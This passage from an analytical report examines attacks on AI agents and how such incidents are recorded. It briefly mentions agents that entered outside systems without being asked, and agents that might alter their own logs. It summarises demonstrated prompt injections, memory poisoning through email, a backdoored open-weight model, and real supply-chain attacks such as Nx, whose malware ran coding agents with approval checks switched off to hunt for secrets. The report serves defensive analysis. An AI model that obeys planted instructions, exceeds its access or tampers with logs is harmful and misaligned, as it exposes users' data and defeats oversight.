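Under the three-way test, all three are model attacks with worse effects. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* describes a later flaw that was partly agent-specific. In one demonstration, Varonis asked Copilot to summarise a web page with hidden instructions. Copilot returned a normal summary, but it also wrote the instructions to its lasting memory, where they could affect later sessions. The memory write is the agent-specific part. Varonis identified the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it in August 2026.

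Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so its finding that nobody exploited a flaw is stronger evidence than the same finding about software on customers' machines. But the finding covers only what Microsoft noticed, and a Reprompt attack would have been hard to notice. The link contained only the opening request, and Varonis points out that nobody could tell from the link what data the attacker was taking.

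### Four findings in July 2026

Four more findings appeared within about ten days in July 2026. They have less in common than The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) suggests. The article treats them as one flaw in four forms, and argues that in each case the model worked properly and the failure was in the system around it.

One case report concerned Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could forge a click to start any of nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's email, documents or calendar. The rogue extension needed permission to run on Claude's website. By default the user still had to approve the task, but in the mode that lets the agent act without asking, the task ran silently. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the 7 July release and confirmed that the weakness was still there,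 seven weeks after Manifold had reported it. As of 14 July, it had no patch or CVE.

Manifold classifies this as indirect prompt injection. The label fits poorly, because the attacker supplies no text and can only choose among prompts that Anthropic wrote. The flaw is an ordinary software fault in which the extension treats a program's click as a person's. It is serious because of what the agent is authorized to do once the button is clicked. LayerX had found a related flaw in the same extension in April and called it a confused-deputy problem.

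The finding about memory is the one most clearly specific to agents. Researchers connected an inbox to a personal agent and sent emails to that inbox from an account they controlled. The emails passed the normal spam filters. In more than half of cases, the agent saved the malicious instructions to its long-term memory without warning the user. The experiment suggests that an attacker would not need many attempts to poison the invoice agent's notes.

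Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep took an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and alter, and trained it on ten tainted examples. The work took about an hour and cost less than £75. The altered model then wrote code with a hidden security hole, even in response to prompts it had not been trained on. The fault was in the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so this was an attack on the model itself, which contradicts The Next Web's summary. David Kaplan of the company Origin built a rigged model that steals data through an email tool, but that attack needs an agent to work.

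The fourth finding was a measurement, not an attack. PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack, and 931 of them changed in six weeks. Vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. On average there was a change every nine minutes, or roughly 6,700 over the period. These were apparently routine product updates. A rug pull also arrives as an update, so a security team that reviewed each connector only once would have little chance of spotting it among thousands of legitimate ones.

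The Next Web reports no victims of any of the four. Researchers kept finding ways into browser agents over the following weeks. In August, a team showed at the Black Hat security conference that emails, calendar invitations and web pages could redirect what ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome did across a user's accounts. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* says the research did not confirm widespread exploitation. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) described a single extension that could take over the AI features of five products.

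### Attacks by real adversaries

In four cases an adversary attacked real users, and an affected company or the discoverer has published an account.

**Amazon Q, July 2025.** Amazon Q Developer is an extension that adds an AI coding assistant to the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, an access token in the build system had broader permissions than it should have. An intruder used it to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the automated release process shipped the code to users in version 1.84.0. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes the code in *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) as designed to call Amazon Q's command-line agent. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025),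 the injected prompt was reportedly a "wiper", meaning that it was intended to make the agent destroy data.

The attack failed because the intruder's code contained a syntax error. AWS says the code failed to execute, while INCIBE says it ran when the extension started but could not complete its call to the agent. On either account the agent never received the request, so the case does not show whether it would have obeyed. AWS found no changes to customers' systems. The 964,000 installations that SC Media mentions are the total over the extension's whole history, not the number of people who received the tainted version.

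SC Media dates that version to 17 July, and AWS published its bulletin on 23 July. Between those dates, someone who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media about the attack. AWS says it discovered the faulty token while investigating a related issue, but does not say in the bulletin who first noticed the malicious code. The attacker got in through an ordinary supply-chain attack. Only the planted request depended on an agent, since a model without tools cannot erase anything.

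**Nx, August 2025.** Nx is a tool for building software, installed about 6 million times a week. On 26 August, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the Nx team, traces the attack to a flaw in an automated check on proposed code changes. The attackers exploited the flaw to steal the token the team used to publish its packages. The malicious versions searched each machine for passwords and keys, tried to get any installed AI coding agents to help, and uploaded the results to public pages on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Members of the Nx community raised the alarm. The packages were available for four hours.

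Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by a cloud security company, counts over 1,700 users whose secrets leaked in this attack. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private code public. Wiz found at least 480 compromised accounts and over 6,700 exposed repositories in this phase, while GitGuardian (2025), which searches GitHub for leaked credentials, counted 10,767 repositories. Even by the lower figure, this was by far the most damaging of the four cases. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and most had not known they were victims.

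The AI step contributed little to the damage. The malware looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the victim's machine, started whichever it found with approval checks switched off, and asked it to list files that might be valuable. GitGuardian examined 366 systems where the malware tried this, and the agent wrote the list on 95 (26%). Wiz found the step succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Some agents lacked credit or a valid login. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it could search stopped almost a quarter of its runs. In many other cases the agent searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files.

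The attackers rewrote the prompt twice during the attack, and one of the new versions made refusals more common. Safety's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* also concludes that the prompts were not very effective and that results varied with the agent installed. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in about 20,000 files taken using the prompts. The whole attack exposed over 2,000 verified secrets, according to reports, so the conventional part of the malware stole nearly all of them.

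The request to the agents was still agent-specific, because it exploited their tools and a setting that lets them act without approval, neither of which a bare model has. But the malware didn't need the agents, since it was already running with the user's access rights and could have searched the disk itself. Wiz suggests that attackers might use AI because it is flexible and its unfamiliar behaviour may escape detection, but that it also gives an attack more ways to fail.

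**postmark-mcp, September 2025.** Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. An impostor used Postmark's name to publish an MCP server on npm that let agents send email through the service. Postmark says the first 15 versions served to win users' confidence. The next one, 1.0.16, contained a backdoor that sent copies of users' emails to an outside server without their knowledge. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV's public record of malicious packages, confirms the version and the behaviour.

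The security company Koi discovered the one-line change when its software flagged version 1.0.16, and it called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world. Koi says the developer did not answer its questions and removed the package from npm. The removal did not protect people who had already installed it.

Nobody has published a count of victims. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were together leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It started with 1,500 weekly downloads, guessed that 20% were in active use, counted each of those as one organisation, and guessed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. But one organisation may download a package many times, and automated systems download packages that nobody uses. Koi itself calls the figures a guess, and they should not be cited as measurements.

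This was both tool poisoning and a rug pull, but the added line would have copied the emails of any conventional program that used the package. It did not deceive a model or influence its choices. The agent mattered mainly because it sent messages without a person looking at each one, and even a person would probably not have seen the extra recipient.

**OpenClaw skills, early 2026.** ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for the always-on agent OpenClaw. In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Koi had audited 2,857 of these skills and found 341 (12%) to be malicious. Of these, 335 used false prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer, a known program that steals data from Apple computers. SC Media's *OpenClaw agents targeted with 341 malicious ClawHub skills* adds that others carried backdoors and keyloggers, which record what a user types. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov found the malicious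 skills with the help of an OpenClaw agent.

Other companies also found malicious skills but did not confirm the percentage. Unit 42 cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks were malicious, and says that Trend Micro separately found skills spreading Atomic Stealer. These percentages are shares of the skills on offer, so they don't measure how many people installed a malicious skill or lost anything.

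Most of these attacks used a familiar method in a new marketplace. Koi describes a person who installs what looks like a useful skill and gets malware with it. The same attack would be agent-specific if an agent read the false prerequisites and installed them itself, but a count of malicious skills doesn't show which happened. Unit 42 warns that a malicious skill gains complete control over the agent's identity and can act through its logged-in sessions. For 335 of the 341 skills, though, the known purpose was to install conventional data-stealing malware.

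The table puts these attacks beside the flaws that researchers demonstrated. It leaves out the connector study, which did not involve an attack.

| Case | How it came to light | Known use and harm | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft | No evidence of malicious use | Model |
| ShareLeak | Capsule Security reported it to Microsoft | Microsoft's status is "Not Exploited" | Model |
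| Reprompt | Varonis reported it to Microsoft | No reported criminal use | Model |
| Claude for Chrome | Manifold Security reported it to Anthropic | No reported victims | Ordinary flaw that gives access to an agent's authority |
| Memory poisoned by email | Research paper | Researchers' own test | Agent-specific |
| Poisoned open-weight model | Semgrep published its experiment | Researchers' own test | Model |
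| Amazon Q | Claim to a news site and AWS's investigation | Real attack, which failed | Ordinary entry, agent-specific request |
| Nx | Alerts from users | Real attack, over 1,700 users lost secrets | Ordinary, with a minor agent-specific step |
| postmark-mcp | Koi's monitoring software | Real attack, number of victims unknown | Ordinary code inside an agent's tool |
| OpenClaw skills | Koi's audit of the marketplace | Real attacks, number of victims unknown | Mostly ordinary |

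### Agents that overstepped without an attacker

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which agents got into outside systems. OpenAI's involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's arose from its evaluations of cybersecurity skills. An investigator could mistake such an incident for a hijacking because the logs could look much the same. In both cases, an agent with valid access makes a series of tool calls that nobody requested and ends up in a system where it does not belong. To tell them apart, the investigator has to find out what triggered the agent's actions. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend recording what an agent reads from and writes to memory, which can expose tampering. They also recommend recording what agents delegate to one another, which can help locate the origin of a breach. Without such records, a company might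 blame an intruder for its own agent's behaviour or dismiss a real hijacking as a model's mistake.

### Whether any method has become a pattern

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a method has been used outside the laboratory. The Nx attack proves that somebody has tried to turn developers' own agents against them and sometimes succeeded. To establish how common this is, we would also need to know how many similar attacks failed or went unnoticed, and how many agents were exposed to them.

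The four real attacks are also a biased sample, because all of them left evidence in public. The Nx attackers uploaded stolen data to public pages. The malicious code in Amazon Q and postmark-mcp was in packages that anyone could inspect, and ClawHub is an open marketplace. An injected email that made one company's agent forward a confidential file would leave no such public evidence. None of the four was a theft by indirect prompt injection, which respondents to NIST named as the top threat. The absence of such thefts from this sample is only weak evidence that they are rare.

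In all four attacks, the attackers distributed malicious software through the channels that supply agents and their developers, so this is clearly an attack pattern. Two of the attacks used genuine products that had been tampered with, and two used fakes. Companies already know this as a supply-chain attack, and they can apply many of their existing defences, such as restricting publishing tokens and checking who released a package.

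The use of a victim's own coding agent is a more interesting candidate. It appeared in Amazon Q and, less than six weeks later, on hundreds of machines in Nx. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* groups both with two other malicious programs, LameHug and PromptLock, as malware that contains prompts for a language model and executes the output. That category is broader than attacks on agents because it includes malware that uses a model whether or not the victim has an agent. Amazon Q and Nx alone barely satisfy the definition, since one of the attempts never reached an agent and the other mostly failed. It is also unclear whether the two were independent, because the Nx attackers could have read about Amazon Q a month earlier.

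The only confirmed case here of a tool server that became malicious after operating normally is postmark-mcp, and one case does not yet establish a pattern. Injections that make an assistant send out private data recur in EchoLeak, ShareLeak, the Salesforce flaw and Reprompt, but researchers found these weaknesses, and none of the cases has a known attacker. Memory poisoning is the strongest candidate for an agent-specific pattern because of the "Summarize with AI" buttons, but the companies behind them wanted publicity. So far, only researchers' demonstrations have used planted memories for theft.

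## Why incident records and surveys reveal so little

An attack that leaves no public traces becomes threat intelligence only if people inside the affected company notice it, reconstruct what happened, identify the cause and report it, and someone then shares the report with other defenders. If each of these five steps succeeded half the time, about 3% of such attacks (0.5⁵) would become threat intelligence. Nobody has measured the real rates, but agents make every step harder.

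### Where the evidence gets lost

Suppose a fraudster plants a false account number in the invoice agent's notes, and a month later the agent pays that account. The payment looks routine because the agent has permission to make payments, the amount is expected, and the recipient appears to be a known supplier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that detection software is usually tuned to normal behaviour and may miss an impostor who uses an agent's identity. A genuine agent that has been misled is at least as hard to spot. The agencies add that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and that tools may act outside the area an operator monitors. The company will probably learn of the theft when the printing firm asks about its unpaid invoice.

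By then, some of the evidence may be gone. The software assembles the text that a model works from for each run, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that hostile content may exist in that text only briefly. If the software has since overwritten the note, the false number is gone too. The log may record the payment but not the reading of the note that led to it. Running the task again may not help, because an agent can act differently on an identical prompt.

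Detailed logs create other problems. The agencies describe them as large, repetitive and loosely structured. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" in the logs of agents that operate a web browser. The log may record a click on a certain region of a page, but the investigator needs to know that the agent pressed "approve". If several agents ran in parallel on machines whose clocks were out of sync, even the order of events may be uncertain.

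A complete log can still fit several explanations. The wrong account number may have come from a fraudster or a misread attachment, or the model may have made it up, and only a record of where the note came from would show which. When agents delegate, the fault may lie with whoever started the task, the data a sub-agent received, a malicious sub-agent or tool, or the communication between them. Sometimes each component worked as designed and the failure arose from their interaction. Experts may also disagree about whether an incident concerns security. If an authenticated user gives an agent a dangerous instruction and the agent carries it out, whether that counts as a security incident depends on the threat model.

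A company that mistakes an attack for an error by its agent has no reason to file a security report. A poisoned memory or a misleading message between agents may also leave evidence only in records that the company never kept. Incident records are therefore likely to undercount agent-specific attacks in particular.

### What a report would need to contain

Pustozerova and colleagues set out to identify what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Two editors compared AI systems with AI agents, starting from official definitions, and drew on contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry, including people at Microsoft, IBM and the security company Snyk. Each expert contributed only in their own field and did not necessarily endorse the rest. Pustozerova and colleagues call the resulting scheme preliminary. It rests on expert judgement, and they did not test it on past incidents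 to see which elements an investigator could do without.

They found proposals for reporting security incidents in other AI systems and non-security incidents in agents, but no standard for reporting security incidents in agents. Their own scheme has 17 elements in three groups. The last column shows the scheme applied to the invoice agent.

| Part of the report | What to record | What it could show in the invoice case |
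|---|---|---|
| The agent and its trajectory | Messages with the user, reasoning text, origin and version of outside data, all data read or written, autonomy allowed and autonomy exercised | When the false number entered the notes, and from which email |
| The agent's capabilities | Trust boundaries, available tools, tool calls with their inputs and responses, actions on the operating system, the agent's identity, the chain of delegation, authentication tokens | That the payment tool worked correctly, and whose permissions it used |
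| Sub-agents and coordination | The planned arrangement of agents, the agents actually used, coordination protocols, messages between agents | Whether the sub-agent that read the invoice supplied the false number |

The scheme repeatedly separates what the design allowed from what happened. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this distinction to Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. An investigator can learn little about the cause of an incident from a list of the tools an agent could have called. Likewise, even if an agent is permitted to publish code by itself, the investigator needs to know whether a person approved the release in question.

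Recording all this would be expensive, and nobody knows how much is enough. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which elements should be mandatory and how long before and after an event the records should cover. In the case of the invoice agent, a log that began on the day of the payment would not include the attack.

### Attacks on the reporting system

Attackers can also target incident reports. A compromised agent might alter its own logs, and an attacker who knows the reporting scheme could design an attack that leaves every required field looking normal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them.

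*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes anchoring evidence in a blockchain, using a cryptographic commitment to each selected log or approval. A commitment works like a fingerprint that stops matching if anyone edits the record. This could help establish when a company detected an incident and what evidence it had at each stage, but it cannot prove that the log was complete or accurate when the software wrote it. According to the paper, such evidence also does not determine whether an incident is reportable or who is responsible.

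A report may also reveal too much. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who targets a system only to force its operator to disclose confidential information. Their scheme uses authentication tokens, and a report that reproduced a working token would give its readers access. They therefore distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the part it should disclose, but how to decide what to disclose is another open question.

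Publishing only totals can still reveal an individual company's losses. If an authority publishes the combined losses from ten reports, and a competitor filed nine of them under false names, the competitor can subtract its own figures to find the tenth company's loss. Reports can also carry hidden data, and an attacker may exploit any agent that helps to write or analyse them. A report that quotes an injection word for word could deliver it to the analyst's AI assistant.

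Pustozerova and colleagues suggest describing incidents in fixed categories instead of narrative, with different levels of detail for the public, researchers and courts. Each category must be broad enough to contain a reasonable number of reports, because a rare combination could identify the victim. But a new method of attack will begin as a rare combination, so the privacy rules could hide the reports that defenders most need.

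Companies may also stay silent to protect their intellectual property. Pustozerova and colleagues cite European aviation as evidence that a duty to report can work. Its rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details, and avoid punishing those who report.

### A legal duty triggered by harm

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. These are incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, harm triggers the duty and compromise alone does not. Flaws such as EchoLeak and Reprompt therefore fall outside it unless they lead to one of these outcomes.

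The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets a high threshold for reporting. A disruption to infrastructure counts as irreversible if, for example, it destroys essential records that nobody can reliably restore. A breach of fundamental rights should be reportable only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale. The draft's examples of incidents and malfunctions are misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, and none mentions an attacker.

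The theft from the invoice agent would probably not be reportable, because paying suppliers does not clearly fit any of the Act's high-risk categories. Recruitment is one of those categories, but if an attacker poisoned a recruitment agent's memory, the provider would have a duty to report only if the agent then caused a qualifying harm, such as excluding many candidates because of their ethnicity.

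The Commission argues that without a high threshold, authorities would receive many reports that require no action. That concern is reasonable, but a high threshold conflicts with the draft's first listed purpose, an early warning system for harmful patterns. Early warning of a new attack depends on reports from companies that caught it before it did serious damage.

A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days for a death and two for a critical-infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that an agent's provider needs procedures to detect such incidents and assess their causes, both of which agents make difficult. The provider must also inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. Deleting a poisoned memory could be such a change,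 since it might destroy evidence, yet it is the fix an engineer would naturally try first.

The Act's logging rules would help only partly. They require automatic logs, kept for at least six months, but do not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. If an attacker planted a false note in an agent's memory in January and the agent first acted on it in August, the company could lawfully have deleted the record of how the note got there.

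Sources disagree about when the reporting duty begins. Pustozerova and colleagues date it from 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The conflict arises because an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems and keeping logs to those later dates but did not postpone Article 73. That article has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. The amended Act also exempts most systems that are on the market before the later dates, unless their design changes significantly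 afterwards. Article 73 will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

Incident reports under the EU AI Act will go to different offices. Providers whose systems run on their own general-purpose models will generally report to the Commission's AI Office, and others to national authorities, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm network act legal, describes a separate duty for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. An attack that worked on several companies' agents could therefore produce reports in several offices, and someone would have to connect them.

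Other European laws come closer to covering a compromise. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. That would include a poisoned memory, but organisations must report only significant incidents, such as those that could severely disrupt their services. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the security of their products. It would not have required a report of EchoLeak, since nobody is known to have exploited it.

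### What incident databases count

Public databases depend on what somebody has disclosed. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draws mainly on news coverage. It tracks incidents, in which an AI system contributed to harm, and hazards, in which it could have. The AI Incident Database catalogues real failures so that developers can avoid repeating them. MITRE runs a channel for organisations to share AI incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues find that it covers AI systems in general and lacks the details that matter for agents.

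Entries in these databases represent different things, and so do entries in the vulnerability and malware records mentioned in earlier sections.

| Record | What one entry represents | What it says about attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | A harm or hazard involving AI | Something only if the coverage identifies an attacker |
| AI Incident Database | A real-world failure involving AI | Something only if the underlying reports identify an attacker |
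| MITRE's incident sharing | An incident that an organisation submitted | As much as the organisation could establish |
| MITRE's ATLAS | A technique or a case study | Sometimes nothing, since some entries rest on research or exercises |
| CVE | A software flaw | Nothing by itself |
| OSV's malicious packages | A harmful software package | That someone published it, but not how many people it harmed |

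The Nx attack could reasonably appear in several of these records, so adding their totals could count it more than once. It could also appear under different headings. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention it among cases of malware that uses AI, but it was also an attack on the victims' own agents.

Pustozerova and colleagues chart AI incidents over time, taking the total from the OECD's monitor and the agent and security incidents from a separate list by Guilherme Jr. They conclude that language models and agents account for a large fraction of AI incidents. The chart is reasonable evidence that disclosed cases are increasing, but the fraction is less reliable because the two collections may have different rules for what to include. The increase could come from wider use of agents or more press attention, even if each agent is no more likely to be attacked than before.

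### Who shares what with whom

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to work with AI developers and governments to compile threat information, track malicious actors and their techniques over time, and agree on common categories across industries. They also recommend a playbook on AI security collaboration from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. However, they do not specify what a shared record about an agent should contain. Information-sharing bodies could fill that gap by adopting some version of the 17 elements.

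Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, where competing companies warn each other about attacks. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI, and in 2026 Mittelsteadt and colleagues still described it as a proposal. They recommend a common standard for security alerts about agents and a global Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, which would combine signals from model developers, cloud companies and other providers.

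Their exchange is meant to detect agents that carry out attacks. The argument for it is that an attacker can spread the work over several models and platforms, so no single company sees enough to recognise the attack. Evidence can be scattered in much the same way when the agent is the victim. In the invoice case, the email provider may have the hostile message, the agent's developer may have a record of the memory write, and the bank may have a record of where the money went. An exchange could connect these records, but only if its members agreed to share evidence about hijacked agents as well as hostile ones.

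### Surveys that find incidents everywhere

Surveys may capture incidents that companies would never report publicly. Several surveys from 2026 suggest that incidents involving agents are common, but their questions and results differ widely.

HiddenLayer (2026), a company that sells AI security, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and announced that agents account for more than one in eight reported AI breaches, which is a share of breaches, not of companies. NHI Mgmt Group's *AI threat landscape report shows agentic systems widening AI risk* adds that 31% of respondents did not know whether they had had an AI breach in the past year, which leaves about 172 who thought they knew. If each of those had suffered exactly one breach, about 22 breaches would have involved agents, and fewer if some had suffered none. The sample size is also unclear, since HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026*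 (2026), the web page for the same report, mentions more than 500 security professionals.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Nearly two-thirds of its 418 respondents reported incidents related to agents in the past year, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Token Security, which sells tools for managing the identities of agents and other software, commissioned the survey. Among the affected organisations, 61% had experienced data exposure and 43% operational disruption. An agent that misunderstands its task can cause either effect without an attacker.

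The highest figure comes from AvePoint, a company that sells software for managing and protecting data. Enterprise DNA reports that 88.4% of the 750 IT leaders in AvePoint's survey said their organisations had experienced at least one agent-related security breach in 12 months. For a random sample, the usual margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.884 × 0.116 ÷ 750) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

so chance alone could not explain such a high result. The formula says nothing about who agreed to take part or what they understood by a breach, and these matter far more.

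ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management* reports that only 38% of respondents to a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, said their organisations had fully or partly adopted agentic AI. An organisation without agents cannot suffer a breach of its own agents, so this result is hard to reconcile with AvePoint's figure for agent breaches if both surveys cover similar organisations and define agents the same way. AvePoint's respondents may work in organisations that adopted agents early, or they may have counted agents that staff use without approval. They may also have counted ordinary chatbots. AvePoint's figure for breaches involving generative AI in general was 89.5%, almost the same as its figure for agents, which suggests that some respondents did not distinguish the two.

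One of AvePoint's categories does sound like an attack. About 330 organisations, or 49.6% of those affected, reported manipulation by "malicious or untrusted inputs". Public case reports describe only a handful of real attacks on agents. Many victims may not have disclosed attacks, but the category is also broad enough to include an agent confused by an inaccurate web page. The survey does not show how much each explanation contributes to the gap.

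| Survey | Respondents | Main result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer | 250, or over 500 | Agents involved in more than 1 in 8 reported AI breaches | Share of breaches, probably based on few cases |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 | Nearly two-thirds had agent-related incidents in a year | Lists effects, which need not involve an attacker |
| AvePoint | 750 | 88.4% had an agent-related breach in a year | May mix agents with other AI |
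| Kroll | Organisations worldwide | 76% had an AI-related security incident in two years | Covers all AI applications and a longer period |
| Arkose Labs | Enterprise leaders | 97% expect a material incident within a year | A forecast, not a count |

Kroll, a consultancy that advises companies on cyber risk, found that the incident rate fell from 89% among organisations with the least mature security to 54% among those with the most mature. Good security may prevent incidents, but mature organisations should also be better at noticing them, which would raise their rate. They may also define an incident more strictly, which would lower it.

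Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, gave its respondents a clearer definition than most, under which a "material" incident had to involve financial loss, customer impact, operational disruption or regulatory exposure. But Arkose asked what they expected to happen, and its question covered any security or fraud incident involving autonomous systems, so an attack by somebody else's agent would also count.

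Some companies with products to sell do not describe a wave of new attacks. The software company ServiceNow's 2026 Risk and Security Outlook, also based on a survey, concludes that AI and general unpredictability are speeding up and connecting existing risks, not introducing entirely new ones. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* likewise finds that AI helps attackers carry out familiar operations faster, and that evidence of entirely novel attack types "remains limited rather than absent". The Sophos report mainly describes attackers who use AI, so its conclusion is only indirect evidence about attacks against agents.

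All these companies would benefit if customers worried about AI security, but the vague questions would be a problem even in a survey with no sponsor. Measuring attacks on agents would require asking respondents whether an outsider caused the incident, whether the attacker succeeded, and what evidence they have for both answers. Many could not answer. In HiddenLayer's survey, 31% did not know whether they had had a breach. That figure probably understates the uncertainty, because a company that keeps no record of its agents' memory and tool calls has little basis for answering "no".

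## Whether attackers have reason to adopt these methods

Surveys and incident records can't show how often attackers target agents, but we can consider whether attackers would gain from it. Besides attacking an agent, they can reach a company's money or data by sending phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or making payments, or by logging in with a password that someone else stole. Whether attackers adopt methods aimed at agents depends on how those methods compare with these other routes.

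### Reasons to expect little adoption

Pustozerova and colleagues write that attackers "overwhelmingly prefer" phishing, credential theft and supply-chain compromise because these are cheaper and more reliable than sophisticated attacks on AI models. They cite two studies, both from before agents were widely used.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for criminals who use adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, altered slightly so that a model misjudges them. Researchers often make these by computing gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the model's output. A search of the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports, returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

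The researchers then studied a commercial phishing detector that uses image classifiers to recognise imitations of well-known websites. In July 2022 its results were uncertain for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these and stopped once they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks on those 100 pages were simple, and similar to ones phishers have used for decades. Phishers had changed the style of a company's name (25 pages), blurred its logo (23) or cropped the image (20), and on some pages they had left out the name or logo.

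The study doesn't prove the claim in its title. Nobody can tell from a blurred logo how the phisher chose the blur. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample also leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely, because the researchers looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about.

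Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They asked what outsiders could see or change in those systems, and compared the answers with what researchers assume in papers on six kinds of attack. All six were possible against at least some of the systems, but research was often "too generous" to the attacker. For example, most papers on poisoning a model's training data assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of it, while 72% of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data. The survey left out people who worked only with products like ChatGPT, which are the most similar to today's agents.

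Neither study compared attacks on AI with phishing or stolen passwords. Everyone in the detector's logs was already a phisher, and Grosse and colleagues measured access rather than attackers' choices. Apruzzese and colleagues do show that attackers who face an AI system tend to use the simplest method that works. This is a good reason to doubt that criminals will adopt the more mathematical attacks on agents, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will hide a plain English sentence in an email, because that is also simple.

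Research on conventional software provides better evidence for slow adoption. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, start from the fact that an exploit (a working method of using a flaw) is expensive to develop but cheap to keep using. Suppose that a flaw affects a share θ of N machines and that their owners patch them at a rate λ. The number still vulnerable after time t is

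N × θ × e^(−λt)

An attacker has little reason to pay for a new exploit while enough machines remain vulnerable to the old one. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will choose flaws that are easy to exploit, use only one per software version, and be slow to replace it. Data on two million attack signatures from the security company Symantec fit these predictions. Earlier research that Allodi and colleagues cite found attacks on only about 100 of 50,000 known vulnerabilities. According to *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018), attackers used the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them at scale.

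By the same logic, criminals who earn well from phishing would be slow to start attacking agents, even if agents were easy to hijack. But the model describes mass attackers. A spy agency that wants one company's documents may be willing to pay to develop an attack for that single target.

### Reasons to expect growth

Google's analysts also assume that attackers weigh costs against benefits, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They say that indirect prompt injection used to be exotic and difficult, and that a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. In their view, more capable systems are now more valuable targets, and attackers have begun to automate their own work with agents, which makes attacks cheaper. Google expects attempts to grow in scale and sophistication. The only trend behind this forecast is the 32% rise in malicious injections, which Google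 published without counts.

The clearest change since the two studies is that outsiders can reach these systems more easily. Few outsiders could alter a company's training data in 2023, but anyone who knows the right email address can send text to an invoice agent, because the agent is designed to read text from outsiders. The attacker usually can't see how the agent responds, though. Only 7% of Grosse and colleagues' respondents described a system that took input from outsiders and hid the output, and the researchers recommended more work on attacks against such systems. An attacker who knows which product a company uses can partly make up for not seeing the output by buying the same product and practising on it.

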